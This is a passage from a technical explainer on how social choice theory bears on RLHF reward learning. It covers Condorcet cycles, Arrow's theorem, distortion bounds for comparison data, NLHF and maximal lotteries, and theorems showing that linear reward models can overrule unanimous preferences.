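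Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount. They prove that standard reward learning is not robust in this way. To fix this, they represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

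In one illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners. The response at the top right has a weight of 37.5%. Adding a near-duplicate beside it raises the combined weight of the two to only 42%, whereas with equal weights the increase would be from 33% to 50%. Under the weighted method, the increase shrinks to zero as the duplicate moves closer to the original. The researchers prove that this method is robust as long as people's rewards change smoothly across the space.

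Procaccia and colleagues also tested both methods on descriptions of Paris written by a language model. The same model played three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward at first, but after near-duplicates were added, descriptions of art did. The weighted rewards hardly changed. The researchers built this case to illustrate the problem, and they caution that it doesn't show how common the problem is.

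After reweighting, the winner no longer depends on the number of paraphrases, but it still depends on green's share of the space. If each colour takes up a third of the volume, red wins. If green takes up less than a fifth, blue wins. The choice of space therefore decides the winner, and people's comparisons don't indicate how large green's region should be.

This dependence disappears if everyone's choices follow a single Bradley–Terry model, because the fitted reward is then the same for every sample of responses.

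### Labels based on majority votes

Some developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. If the majority is always recorded correctly, every P(y, z) becomes 0 or 1, and the same proof shows that the reward follows the Copeland rule, ranking responses by how many opponents they beat. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue wins. Any Condorcet winner comes first under this rule, whatever the sample, because nothing else can beat every opponent.

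A few votes per pair may not be enough. Suppose the five people represent the proportions in a large population, and each label is the majority vote of three people drawn at random from it. Blue then wins 65% of its comparisons instead of 60%, but it needs more than two-thirds to overtake red. With five voters per label it wins 68%, which is just enough.

Majority labels also don't record how close each vote was, so 51% counts the same as 99%. And if the majorities form a cycle, adding a near-duplicate can again change which answer ranks first. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win. Adding a second version of B gives A another win and moves it into first place.

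### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A better loss function might not avoid all of these problems, because the two most famous theorems of social choice theory limit what any voting rule can do.

| | Arrow's theorem | Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Options | At least three | At least three that can win |
| Input | A ranking from each of finitely many people | The same, without ties |
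| Allowed preferences | Every combination of rankings | Every combination of rankings |
| Output | One complete ranking without cycles | Exactly one winner |
| Requirements | Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks higher. Independence: the order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B | Nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking |
| No dictator | Nobody's strict preferences always become the group's | Nobody always gets their favourite among the possible winners |

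Each theorem states that no rule meets every condition in its column.

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward violates independence but satisfies Arrow's other conditions. For example, if the two people who prefer red move green from second place to last, all five people still order red and blue as before, but everyone now prefers blue to green. Blue's score rises to 8 while red's stays at 7, so blue wins.

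The same change shows how people can manipulate the result. If the two really prefer blue to green, they can claim the opposite and get red. If ties go to red, only one of them needs to do this. Paid labellers may have little reason to misreport their preferences, but users who know that their feedback trains a model might.

The theorems apply to reward learning only as far as their conditions do, and three of these conditions are doubtful.

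- Rankings only. One comparison from each person reveals no more than an order, but ratings, or repeated answers with Bradley–Terry noise, also reveal strength. Adding up the ratings meets unanimity and a version of independence, and has no dictator. But this requires a point on one person's scale to mean the same as a point on another's. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result survives if each person's scale is arbitrary. Ratings don't prevent manipulation either, because people can exaggerate.
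- Unrestricted preferences. Suppose that the options lie on a line, such as answers from short to long, and that everyone likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite length. With an odd number of people, majority preferences then contain no cycle, and choosing the median favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, presents such "single-peaked" preferences as an escape from the impossibility.
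- A deterministic output. A reward function does give one ranking, as Arrow's theorem requires. But a chatbot draws its answers at random, so the policy need not have a single winner. Returning the favourite of a randomly chosen person is immune to manipulation and has no dictator. In the colour example, it gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Maximal lotteries, another kind of random rule, meet probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions.

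Nobody in the colour example ranks red last, so the preferences are single-peaked with red in the middle. The median favourite is blue. A rule that follows the majority and can't be manipulated therefore exists for these five people, but the Bradley–Terry loss is a different rule. Since such a rule exists, Arrow's theorem can't explain why blue loses.

### Claims about what carries over to AI

Mishra argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) that Arrow's theorem rules out a universally acceptable way to align AI by democratic voting over RLHF feedback. This is right if it means that every method must give up one of Arrow's conditions. It doesn't follow that all methods are equally bad, or that giving up the independence condition is a disaster. Dai and Fleisig point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) that social choice and RLHF differ in ways that prevent such theorems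 from applying directly.

Mishra also uses Sen's theorem about personal rights, which shows that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide some private matter. Suppose an assistant can tell crude jokes to Ann, to Bob or to nobody. Ann would most like nobody to hear them, but would rather hear them herself than have Bob enjoy them. Bob would most like Ann to hear them, and would rather hear them himself than have nobody hear them. If each decides about their own conversations, "nobody" beats "Ann" and "Bob" beats "nobody". But both prefer "Ann" to "Bob", which completes a cycle. Giving each user a personal model removes the conflict only if users don't care how other people's models behave.

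Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) relies on theorems from population ethics instead. These show that no complete ranking of possible populations, which may differ in size, can satisfy several strong moral intuitions at once. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a strict objective function, and proposes uncertain objectives, such as a probability distribution over rankings. The theorems apply to any reward that ranks such populations, learned or not. But they would hold even if everyone agreed, and most choices between chatbot answers don't involve comparing populations. An uncertain objective also only spreads the violations across different intuitions, and the system still has to act. If three intuitions form a cycle, every ranking violates at least one of them, so under any distribution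 at least one intuition is violated with a probability of at least a third.

Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) is closer to how reward learning works. Nobody votes on every issue, and the rule uses only a sample of people's views on particular issues. Qiu uses learning theory to bound how far a decision based on the sample can differ from one based on the whole population. On a single yes-or-no issue, for example, 1,000 random answers estimate the level of support to within five percentage points at least 98% of the time. Qiu also proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's for this setting, and collecting more data reduces the sampling error without reducing the conflict between the theorems' conditions. These theorems answer the objection that Arrow's theorem requires complete rankings from everyone, though a method can still avoid the impossibility by giving up a condition.

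### Two results about majorities

In 2025, the same five researchers published two results that seem to conflict. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, in its model of preferences, a reward almost never represents what majorities want. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) proves that RLHF follows majority preferences under assumptions the researchers consider realistic.

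Liu and colleagues first show that, when there are no ties, a reward function can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Without cycles, the majority preferences rank the responses, and any rewards that decrease down the ranking agree with every majority.

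They then ask how likely a cycle is when a fixed panel of at least three people ranks more and more responses. In the simplest case, everyone's ranking is random. Three people can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the chance is 5.6%. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or 0.3%. The chance of at least one cycle therefore approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

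The result also holds for the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response from those that remain, with probability proportional to each response's fixed weight. If the weights stay between fixed positive limits, every group of three responses still has a minimum positive chance of forming a cycle.

But these cycles come from the small panel, not the population. In the Luce model, a random person ranks i above j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where the λs are the weights. This equals σ(log λᵢ − log λⱼ), so the population follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with log λ as the reward. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three people produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than 0.1% of the time. If the number of people grows and the responses stay the same, the impossibility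 disappears. In the theorem, cycles become certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) summarizes it as if the number of annotators grew instead.

Some cycles would remain no matter how many people took part. If a third of the population ranks three options A, B, C, a third ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Luce model excludes populations like this, so the theorem doesn't show how common they are.

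Xiao and colleagues assume that each pair of responses has just one label, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1 and the reward follows the Copeland rule. If the recorded labels contain a Condorcet winner, it gets the highest reward. If they contain no cycle, the reward ranks all the responses in the order the labels imply.

| | Liu and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose majority | A fixed panel in which everyone ranks every response | The single label recorded for each pair |
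| What the reward must do | Agree with every majority | Agree with every majority if there is no cycle, and rank any Condorcet winner first |
| Result | Almost always impossible with many responses | Always achieved |

The two theorems are compatible because Liu and colleagues show that the task is impossible when there is a cycle, and Xiao and colleagues don't require the reward to do it in that case. Liu and colleagues also prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. For a panel of three, it falls at a rate of roughly one over the square root of that number. Xiao and colleagues' guarantee would therefore rarely apply to preferences like these.

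When a pair has only one label, that label can also differ from what most people prefer. Suppose each of the three pairs in the colour example gets one label from a random person. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24% of the time. The reward correctly follows the labels, which favour red more often than blue. If new people keep labelling the same pairs, the recorded win rates approach the true ones, and red becomes certain to win.

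Xiao and colleagues offer their theorem to explain why RLHF works well in practice. They are right that a comparison usually has only one label, though they acknowledge that this is largely because of cost. Their proof also requires a label for every pair, which for 1,000 responses means 499,500 labels. The single-label result describes a network that treats every pair as unique, but in practice a response may appear in only one comparison, and the reward model has to generalize from similar ones. If a thousand comparisons between different phrasings of "blue" and "red" each get one label, about 60% of the labels will favour blue. A network that scores the colour and ignores the phrasing learns that 60%, which brings back the Borda ranking.

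Dong and colleagues study this effect of the network's internal representation. If a reward model can't distinguish A from C, it treats them as the same response, and any cycle among A, B and C disappears. They split the loss above the achievable minimum into a part from merging different responses and a part from forcing the remaining preferences into one reward. A finer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second. In tests that included ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

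Those tests are evidence that a single reward fits real preferences imperfectly, but they don't measure how often cycles occur. The second part of the loss can be positive without any cycle. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the majorities don't form a cycle, but under the Bradley–Terry model the first two percentages imply that 69% prefer A to C.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study that found cycles in real data. They also note that labellers typically rank only a few responses, which is far from the limit their theorem describes. Measuring how common cycles are in a population would require labels from many people on the same pairs, and datasets with one label per comparison don't include such repeated labels.

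## How much is lost when people only compare answers?

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. If the true value of an answer is its average utility across people, two answers can have the same win rate and very different true values. How much value can be lost this way depends on how people choose, how many questions each person answers, and what else the developer knows about them.

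### Equal win rates, unequal averages

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities as the reward and η = 5. About 20% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. The rest value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks B 62% of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons. But A has an average utility of 0.20 and B only 0.08. If we swap the names of the two answers, A still wins half of the comparisons, but B has the higher average. Even with unlimited comparisons, we can't tell these two populations apart if each person makes only one comparison.

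The logistic curve causes this because it flattens out. A lead of 0.1 raises the win rate 12 points above 50%, while a lead of 1 raises it 49 points, only four times as much for ten times the lead. Four mild preferences for B therefore cancel one strong preference for A. If the curve were a straight line, the win rate would depend only on the average lead, and counting wins would show which answer has the higher average. Halpern and colleagues point out that any curve other than a straight line leaves the average ambiguous, even for one prompt with two answers.

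### The best possible guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion. This is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that a method returns, for the population where this ratio is worst. They assume unlimited people and individual Bradley–Terry choices, as in the example. If each person makes one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

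(η/2)·(1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 2.53 at η = 5.

The proof extends the example by replacing B with 99 answers that everyone values exactly as they valued B. Every pair of answers now splits people evenly, so the data would be the same whichever answer played the role of A. A method can do no better than guess among the 100 answers, which gives an average utility of 0.081. Always choosing A would give 0.199, which is 2.45 times as much. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the number of answers grows and the mild preference shrinks towards zero.

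Gölz and colleagues consider the case where someone picks their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time. Then η is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues call quite reasonable for a worst case.

The ratio can exaggerate the loss. It is closest to 2.53 when the mild preference is nearly zero, but then A's average utility is nearly zero too. In this family of examples, the absolute loss peaks at about 0.21, when the mild preference is 0.35 and the ratio is 2.04. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility would leave all the comparisons unchanged but reduce the ratio between A and B from 2.5 to 1.1.

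### Bounding the curve with straight lines

Although the choice curve isn't straight, it lies between straight lines, and this is enough for a guarantee. Write U(x) for the average utility of answer x. For any two answers,

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4)·U(x) − (σ(η) − 1/2)·U(y)

To see why, consider the difference between one person's utility for x and their utility for y. When the difference is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope η/4. When it is negative, the curve lies below the line joining its values at −1 and 0, which has slope σ(η) − 1/2. Because utilities are never negative, the right-hand side is at least as high as the relevant line in both cases. Averaging the inequality over people then leaves only average utilities on the right-hand side.

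At η = 5 the two slopes are 1.25 and 0.493. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with the best answer y, the left-hand side is not negative, so U(x) is at least 0.493/1.25, or 39%, of U(y). The distortion is then at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53, which equals the lower bound. So a method achieves the best possible guarantee if its output wins at least half of its comparisons with the best answer. But the method's input doesn't specify which answer is best.

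### What RLHF guarantees

Without a KL limit, RLHF chooses the answer with the highest Borda score. This answer does at least as well against a randomly sampled answer as the best answer does, but it need not beat the best answer directly. The proof therefore has to apply the straight lines twice, which squares the factor. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which RLHF does worse than the best possible guarantee. The table gives values computed from their formulas.

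| Sharpness η | Best possible guarantee | RLHF's distortion without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

The loss is smallest when choices are noisiest, because the curve is then almost straight over the range of possible leads.

A limit on KL divergence can make RLHF much worse. In a version of their example at η = 5, 3% of people value B at 1 and the other answers at 0. The other 97% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. C is the best answer, but the reference policy almost never gives it, so a policy that must stay close to the reference can only choose between A and B. The average value is 0.194 for A and 0.03 for B.

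Suppose that C makes up 99% of the answers sampled for comparison, and A and B 0.5% each, so A and B are almost always compared with C. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C because it has a few strong supporters, while A wins 3.2%. RLHF therefore gives B the higher reward, and the policy moves to B, even though B has less than a sixth of A's average utility. In a similar example at η = 10, the chosen answer is 500 times worse than the alternative. In general, the distortion can grow exponentially with η.

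The example works only if the sampled answers are very different from the reference policy's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much RLHF can lose when the two distributions match. A 2026 follow-up by Oko and others, cited by Halpern and colleagues, describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

The distortion has no limit if developers don't draw the two answers in a comparison independently. Suppose three equally large groups all value the first answer at 1/3. The second answer is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the other two. Its average value is slightly lower, 0.325 instead of 0.333, but at η = 5 it wins 50.9% of comparisons with the first, because two moderate gains affect the win rate more than one large loss. Repeating this step produces a chain in which each answer narrowly beats the one before, while average utility falls towards zero. If nearly all comparisons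 are between neighbours in the chain, the last answer gets the highest reward.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' comparisons, fits the same Bradley–Terry loss. Gölz and colleagues worry about its rankings because it shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs aren't independent draws either.

### Randomizing over answers

When majorities form a Condorcet cycle, every single answer loses to some other answer, which might be the best one. Suppose A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 55%. The margins of victory are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Now give each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two:

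| Answer | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 4/7 |
| B | 0.1 | 1/7 |
| C | 0.2 | 2/7 |

This lottery's average margin against A is (1/7)(−0.2) + (2/7)(0.1) = 0. Its average margins against B and C are also zero, so no answer beats it on average. A lottery with this property is called a maximal lottery. One always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a symmetric game where two players each pick an answer and the more popular answer wins. If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always gives that answer.

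A maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against every answer, including the unknown best one. Applying the straight lines once then shows that its distortion is at most 2.53 at η = 5, so randomizing attains the optimal bound. Always choosing A in the cycle would give a weaker guarantee. C might be the best answer, and A wins only 45% of comparisons with C, so the inequality guarantees only that A's utility is at least 0.39 times C's utility, minus 0.04.

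Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to whole policies. Instead of a reward model, developers train a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. They then train a policy against other versions of itself until no allowed policy beats it. Gölz and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy within the same KL limit, NLHF keeps the optimal guarantee for any limit, reference policy or way of choosing pairs. The proof only requires that a mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. In the example where RLHF moved to B, NLHF would move to A, because A beats B 71% of the time.

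To get this guarantee, the developer needs win rates for every pair of answers that might matter, or a model that predicts them well, while a reward model needs only one score per answer. Another drawback is that users may get different answers to the same question, which may be fine for holiday advice but less so for a moral dilemma.

### Changing how people choose

These bounds depend on noise in people's choices. In the earlier example of five people choosing among colours, three prefer blue to red. Red has the higher average utility if second choices are worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blue does if they are worth 0.1. People who always pick the colour they prefer give the same answers in both cases. With noisy choices at η = 5, red wins 62% of comparisons with blue in the first case and 40% in the second, so the colour with the higher average utility wins most comparisons in both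 cases. People who only slightly prefer blue often pick red, which reveals how weak their preference is.

Without noise, the possible loss grows with the number of options. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) summarizes the classical results for m options, which assume that each person's utilities add up to 1 and that people report complete, accurate rankings. The best randomized rule then has a distortion of order √m, and the best deterministic rule has a distortion of order m². For 10,000 options, that is 100 and 100 million, ignoring constants. With Bradley–Terry noise, the distortion depends on η instead of m. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) derives bounds for noisy rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options.

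Assuming some structure in people's utilities can also give distortion bounds that don't depend on the number of options, m. Ge and colleagues describe each option by d non-negative features, such as accuracy and brevity, and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. Each option's features add up to 1, as do each person's weights. With accurate rankings, the best randomized rule then has a distortion of order √d, and the best deterministic rule has one between order d² and order d³. Adding thousands of paraphrases doesn't weaken these bounds. They are useful when a few known features capture what people care about, but a language model's internal representation may have thousands of features, and √d is 64 when d is 4,096.

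### Asking each person more

The populations that look identical when each person makes one comparison can be told apart when each person makes two. In the earlier example with 100 answers, about 20% of people love A. If each person compares A with two other answers, and their two choices are independent given their utilities, A wins both comparisons 31% of the time, because the people who love A pick it twice. Any other answer wins both of its comparisons 25% of the time. Asking each person for the best of three answers also distinguishes the populations. If people choose each answer with probability proportional to exp(η × utility), A wins 38% of the time against two other answers, while in a choice among three answers other than A, each wins a third of the time.

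Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify how common each type of preference is, if utilities are linear in known features and some mild further conditions hold. They report that best-of-three questions provide nearly complete identification in a related model. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel, but using them requires a model that distinguishes answers slowed by weak preferences from those slowed by long texts or distractions.

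RLHF and NLHF can't use this extra information about A. If the mild preference for the other answers were slightly stronger, A would lose to each of them by a narrow majority and still have more than twice their average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with several comparisons per person, the lower bound of 2.53 applies to any method that gives such an answer with probability at most 1/m, as both RLHF and NLHF do. To do better, a method must sometimes give an answer that loses every majority vote, which many people would consider undemocratic.

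Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how much data it takes to rank options by average utility without assuming anything about how different people's utilities are related. Each person compares the same pair of options d times. One method estimates the difference in utility between the two options for each person by maximum likelihood, restricts each estimate to the range from −1 to 1, and averages the estimates over people. This method can require d to be of order 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options, because the restriction cuts off overestimates for people with the strongest preferences but leaves the underestimates.

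One of their better methods estimates the lead of someone who picks x in W of d comparisons as

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / η, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0

If p is the person's true probability of picking x, the average of this estimate is the sum of the first d terms of the series (1/η)·Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k. The full series adds up to the true lead. The remaining terms shrink exponentially, so on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions are enough. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this order. Another of their methods stops after a random number of repetitions and needs only a constant number on average.

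The constants depend on η and can be large. For someone with a lead of 1, reducing the bias of the estimate above to about 0.01 takes 10 repetitions at η = 1 but about 300 at η = 5. The theorem also treats each repetition as a fresh draw, but real people would remember their earlier answers. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

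The method also requires a known η and assumes that it is the same for everyone. Repeated choices reveal only η times a person's lead, so we can't tell someone who answers carefully from someone who feels strongly. Using a common η gives careful people more influence, and any correction requires judging how to compare one person's utility with another's.

Even if developers knew everyone's utilities, they would still have to decide what to maximize. One answer might be worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but maximizing the product of utilities, a more egalitarian goal, favours the first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if utilities are linear in known features and each person's preferences are known, maximizing a weighted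 sum of utilities is a linear optimization problem. Developers can add limits on harm to individuals or groups, but they have to choose those limits and the weights.

### Different answers for different groups

A developer who knows something about each user doesn't have to give everyone the same lottery. If half of the users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half have the opposite preferences, any lottery between A and B that everyone shares gives an average value of 0.5, while giving each half its favourite gives an average of 1.

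*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal guarantee to many groups at once. One could run NLHF on each group if the groups were separate, but a user may be both a parent and a coffee expert. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, too many to learn separately. The paper's method, GLHF, keeps one lottery per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for that user's groups. Each comparison updates every group the user belongs to.

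With enough data, every group's distortion relative to its own best lottery is at most 2.53 at η = 5, even though each person makes only one comparison. The guarantee improves if members agree. If a group's best lottery gives members 0.05 less on average than their individual favourites would, GLHF loses at most about 0.08 relative to that lottery. It loses nothing if members share a favourite that the KL limit allows. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the original lower bound still applies.

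The number of people required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of the population, the same accuracy requires about ten times as many people in total as if it made up 10%. The developer must also choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to each, both in training and in use. People whose needs don't match any chosen group get no specific protection.

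Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The people were divided into six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, expertise and whether they had children. The researchers generated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured average utility on ratings held out from training. In a second study, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group.

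| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

These comparisons had no noise, so the theory gave no guarantee, but the results at η = 4 were similar. In the coffee study, NLHF raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups, which is why it did worse on this measure than choosing a coffee at random. Random choice did almost as well as GLHF, so this study could show only a small benefit. The gap was much larger for the answers about the sky, two of which were wrong, but people did not rate those answers.

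## Why can a reward model overrule a unanimous preference?

When everyone prefers one answer to another, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward always ranks the preferred answer higher, because it ranks answers by Borda score. Anyone who prefers the worse answer to some third answer must also prefer the better answer to that third one. The better answer therefore wins at least as often as the worse one against every third answer, and it wins every direct comparison between the two.

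A real reward model computes scores from features that answers share, so it can't change one answer's score without changing others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first.

### The theorem and its conditions

Linear social choice describes each answer by a list of numerical features x and scores it by a weighted sum, r = θ·x. Training changes only the weights θ. A reward model works this way if developers freeze a language model's internal features and train a single final layer on top, though in practice they often train the features too. In this model, each person also ranks the answers by a weighted sum of the features, using their own weights.

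Training adds up a loss ℓ(reward of the rejected answer − reward of the preferred answer) over all people and all pairs. The theorem requires that ℓ can fall below its value at zero, so that giving two answers different rewards can lower the loss. It also requires ℓ to be either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. The Bradley–Terry, hinge and exponential losses all meet these conditions. For every such loss, there are answers and people for which the best-fitting weights reverse a unanimous preference. The same cases violate majority consistency, which requires the fitted reward to reproduce the majority ranking whenever one exists and some weights can produce it.

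Some linear reward always respects unanimity, because any one person's weights rank every unanimous pair correctly. Minimizing the loss can still produce a reward that overrules a unanimous preference, because that reward has a lower loss. The model class is therefore not too small, and a shortage of data can't explain the failure either, because the theorem assumes that everyone ranks every answer.

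The theorem may matter little for large groups, where unanimity is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, apply it instead to a small number of written principles, treating each principle as a voter. Constitutional AI, for example, has a model compare answers according to such principles. A reward model that violates unanimity in this setting could give the lower reward to an answer that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another.

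### One person and a limit on the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy's smallest example has one voter, so nobody disagrees, but the length of θ is limited to 1. The voter's weights are (ε, 1), and the three answers have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−δ, δ). Suppose the features are detail and accuracy, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the voter | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
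| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter prefers C to B because accuracy counts twice as much as detail. But the best weights of length 1, about (0.998, 0.055), rank B above C. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the other answers mainly in detail, so weight on detail widens both leads. Weight on accuracy mainly helps with the comparison between C and B, where the features differ by only 0.1. The total loss is 1.34 with the best weights and at least 1.49 with any weights of length 1 that don't rank B above C.

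Without the limit, there would be no conflict, because multiplying the voter's own weights by 100 gives leads of 50, 45 and 5 points, all in the right order, with almost no loss. Loosening the limit is also enough. In this example, the fitted reward ranks C above B once the permitted length exceeds √2·log(1 + 2/δ), which is about 4.3 at δ = 0.1.

### How disagreement limits the weights

Ordinary reward learning may set no explicit limit on θ, but disagreement has a similar effect. If two-thirds of people prefer one answer and a third prefer the other, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the preferred answer leads by log 2, or about 0.69 points. Scaling up the weights would make that lead too large. Disputed comparisons constrain every weight once their feature differences span as many independent directions as there are features. Those weights then determine the lead in a unanimous pair,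 unless the pair affects the loss enough to change them.

Ge and colleagues' proof uses six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that four are enough. In the following version, two-thirds of people have weights (1, 4), so they value both detail and accuracy, but accuracy four times as much. The other third have weights (−1, 0), so they want less detail and don't care about accuracy.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward |
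|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers D to C, the majority for its accuracy and the minority for its brevity. The groups disagree about the other five pairs, and those disputes hold the weights near (0.34, 0.19). These weights value detail more than accuracy, so D comes last. (The published proof gives the majority weights of (1, 1), under which they would prefer C to D. Steeper weights such as (1, 4) correct this slip.)

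A gap of 0.002 points between two nearly identical answers is harmless in itself, but a linear reward makes the same mistake for every pair that differs in the same direction, including pairs nobody has compared. Suppose one answer scores 1 lower on detail and 0.5 higher on accuracy than another. Everyone values it one point more, but its reward is 0.24 lower. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, optimization would multiply the odds of the answer nobody prefers, relative to the other, by about 11.

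### Do larger models solve the problem?

More capacity solves the problem for any fixed set of answers. In the four-answer example, one extra feature that distinguishes D from the rest would let the weights produce any combination of rewards, and the unrestricted result would apply. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that no fixed amount of capacity is enough for every set of answers.

The first extension covers rewards that are polynomials in the features, up to any fixed degree k. It needs k(k + 1) + 2 answers with two features each, which is 8 answers at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. Two-thirds of people care only about the first feature, x, and a third only about the second, y. Two of the answers start at the same point, (0, 0). The proof places the others so that −x − y gives every answer its ideal reward and no other polynomial of degree k or less does. This is possible because answers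 with more x have much less y, so −x − y ranks them as the majority does. One of the two coinciding answers then moves to (δ, δ). Everyone prefers it to the one left at (0, 0), since it has more of both features. But if δ is small enough, the best-fitting polynomial stays close to −x − y and ranks the moved answer lower, which violates majority consistency as well as the unanimous preference.

The other extension covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. For every width of at least 2, unanimity can fail under some limit on the size of the parameters. The construction uses 27 answers at width 2 and about 1.5 million at width 100. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

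These theorems prove that for each model capacity there is a set of answers on which the model fails, but a model with more capacity may succeed on that same set. The eight answers that make polynomials of degree 2 fail don't do so at degree 7, because a polynomial of degree 7 can give any eight points any rewards. Similarly, in the one-voter example, any fixed length limit is too low to rank C above B when δ is small enough, but a higher limit is enough for that δ. A limit of 5 is enough at δ = 0.1, while at δ = 0.001 the limit has to exceed about 10.8.

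Using a larger reward model therefore helps if the set of answers stays the same, but a language model can always produce new ones. The theorems don't establish how often a larger reward model would be given a set of answers on which it overrules a unanimous preference.

### Choosing the comparisons

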